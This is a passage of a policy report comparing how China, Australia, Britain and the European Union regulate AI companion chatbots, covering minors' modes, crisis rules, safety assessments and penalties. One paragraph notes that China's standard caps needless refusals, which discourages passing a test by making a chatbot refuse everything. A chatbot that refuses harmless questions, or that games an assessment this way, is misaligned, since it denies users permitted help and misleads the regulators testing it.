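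The draft would have required providers to offer a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. It would also have required them to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and to give guardians controls and real-time information, as GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025) reports. Under the draft's text, guardians could block particular characters and stop a child from spending money. Providers had to identify likely minors and switch them to the restricted mode, with a way to appeal.

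The draft also covered dependence among adults. It barred providers from designing a service to replace human contact or make users dependent. Providers had to watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, remind anyone who had talked for two hours to take a break, and let users leave easily.

Its crisis rule was the most demanding anywhere. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Suppose an app has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them make such threats, a share taken from OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. If each takeover lasted 45 minutes, the app would need about 30 full-time counsellors, before allowing for false alarms or night shifts. An app with 100 million weekly users would need about 3,000. The rule also had no clear exception for children endangered by their own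 guardians.

### China's rules as adopted

The regulator and four other authorities adopted the measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*. They took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the final version covers AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. That includes companions and virtual relationships. The provider of a general-purpose assistant might avoid the rules by arguing that the assistant's emotional conversations aren't "ongoing", much as ChatGPT might fall outside some American laws.

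AI services in China can't generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026). The final measures also appear to bar virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, which the draft would have allowed with a guardian's consent. They appear less strict than the draft on crises. When a life is at risk, providers must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which they can automate. They no longer seem to need a person to take over the conversation, which would have required thousands of staff.

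China comes closest to requiring proof of safety before release. The measures require safety assessments, which the draft required for a launch, a major change, or reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Since 2023, companies have also had to register many public AI services with the regulator. A 2024 technical standard, which has since become a national standard, specifies what to test. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

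No other system described here has a numerical pass mark. But the standard features political content prominently, and a 90% pass rate would be far too low for conversations about suicide. The standard's limit on needless refusals is a better idea because it discourages companies from passing a test by making the chatbot refuse everything.

### Evidence, general duties and detailed control

The table compares the main rules in December 2026, apart from the Australian duty that hasn't started.

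| | Australia | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Many, through several codes | Those with user sharing, search or pornography | All, but only for harmful exploitation | Those with ongoing emotional interaction |
| Before release | Risk assessment for companion features | Risk assessment, if covered | No check specific to companions | Safety assessment, and registration for many services |
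| In a crisis | No detailed protocol | Some referrals, if covered | No protocol | Intervention and contact with a guardian |
| For minors | No sexual or self-harm material | Protection from harmful content, if covered | No harmful exploitation of their age | Special mode, and limits on content and relationships |
| Heaviest penalty | A$49.5 million | £18 million or 10% of revenue | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

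Australia's notices produced results within months, at little cost to the regulator, but their weakness is that they relied on evidence from the companies. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work. She called for stronger powers to examine the systems themselves. A regulator could also open test accounts, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT, and compare the chatbot's replies with the company's answers to the notice.

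A general duty to assess risk can cover products that lawmakers did not foresee, but companies may do the assessment badly. When Bunting discussed chatbots in 2025, he also warned that several large platforms would have to update weak or incomplete assessments under Britain's act. Those platforms had many lawyers, so small companion apps are unlikely to do better unless someone checks their assessments. Australia's duty may work better than Britain's because it covers chatbots directly and could let the regulator choose the benchmarks.

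Detailed rules specify what engineers must build, and an inspector can easily check for a break reminder or a mode for minors. China can also enforce such rules in ways that democracies would struggle to copy or shouldn't want to. Many Chinese services require a phone number tied to the user's real identity, which makes it easier to find minors but allows little anonymous use. The monitoring that detects suicidal teenagers could also detect political critics. The study of China's gaming limits suggests that detailed rules don't guarantee results.

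The Chinese measures have applied for less than five months, and there seem to be no public figures on how many minors have moved to the restricted mode or how often providers have contacted guardians. Without them, nobody outside the companies and the regulator can tell whether the rules have reached children in danger.
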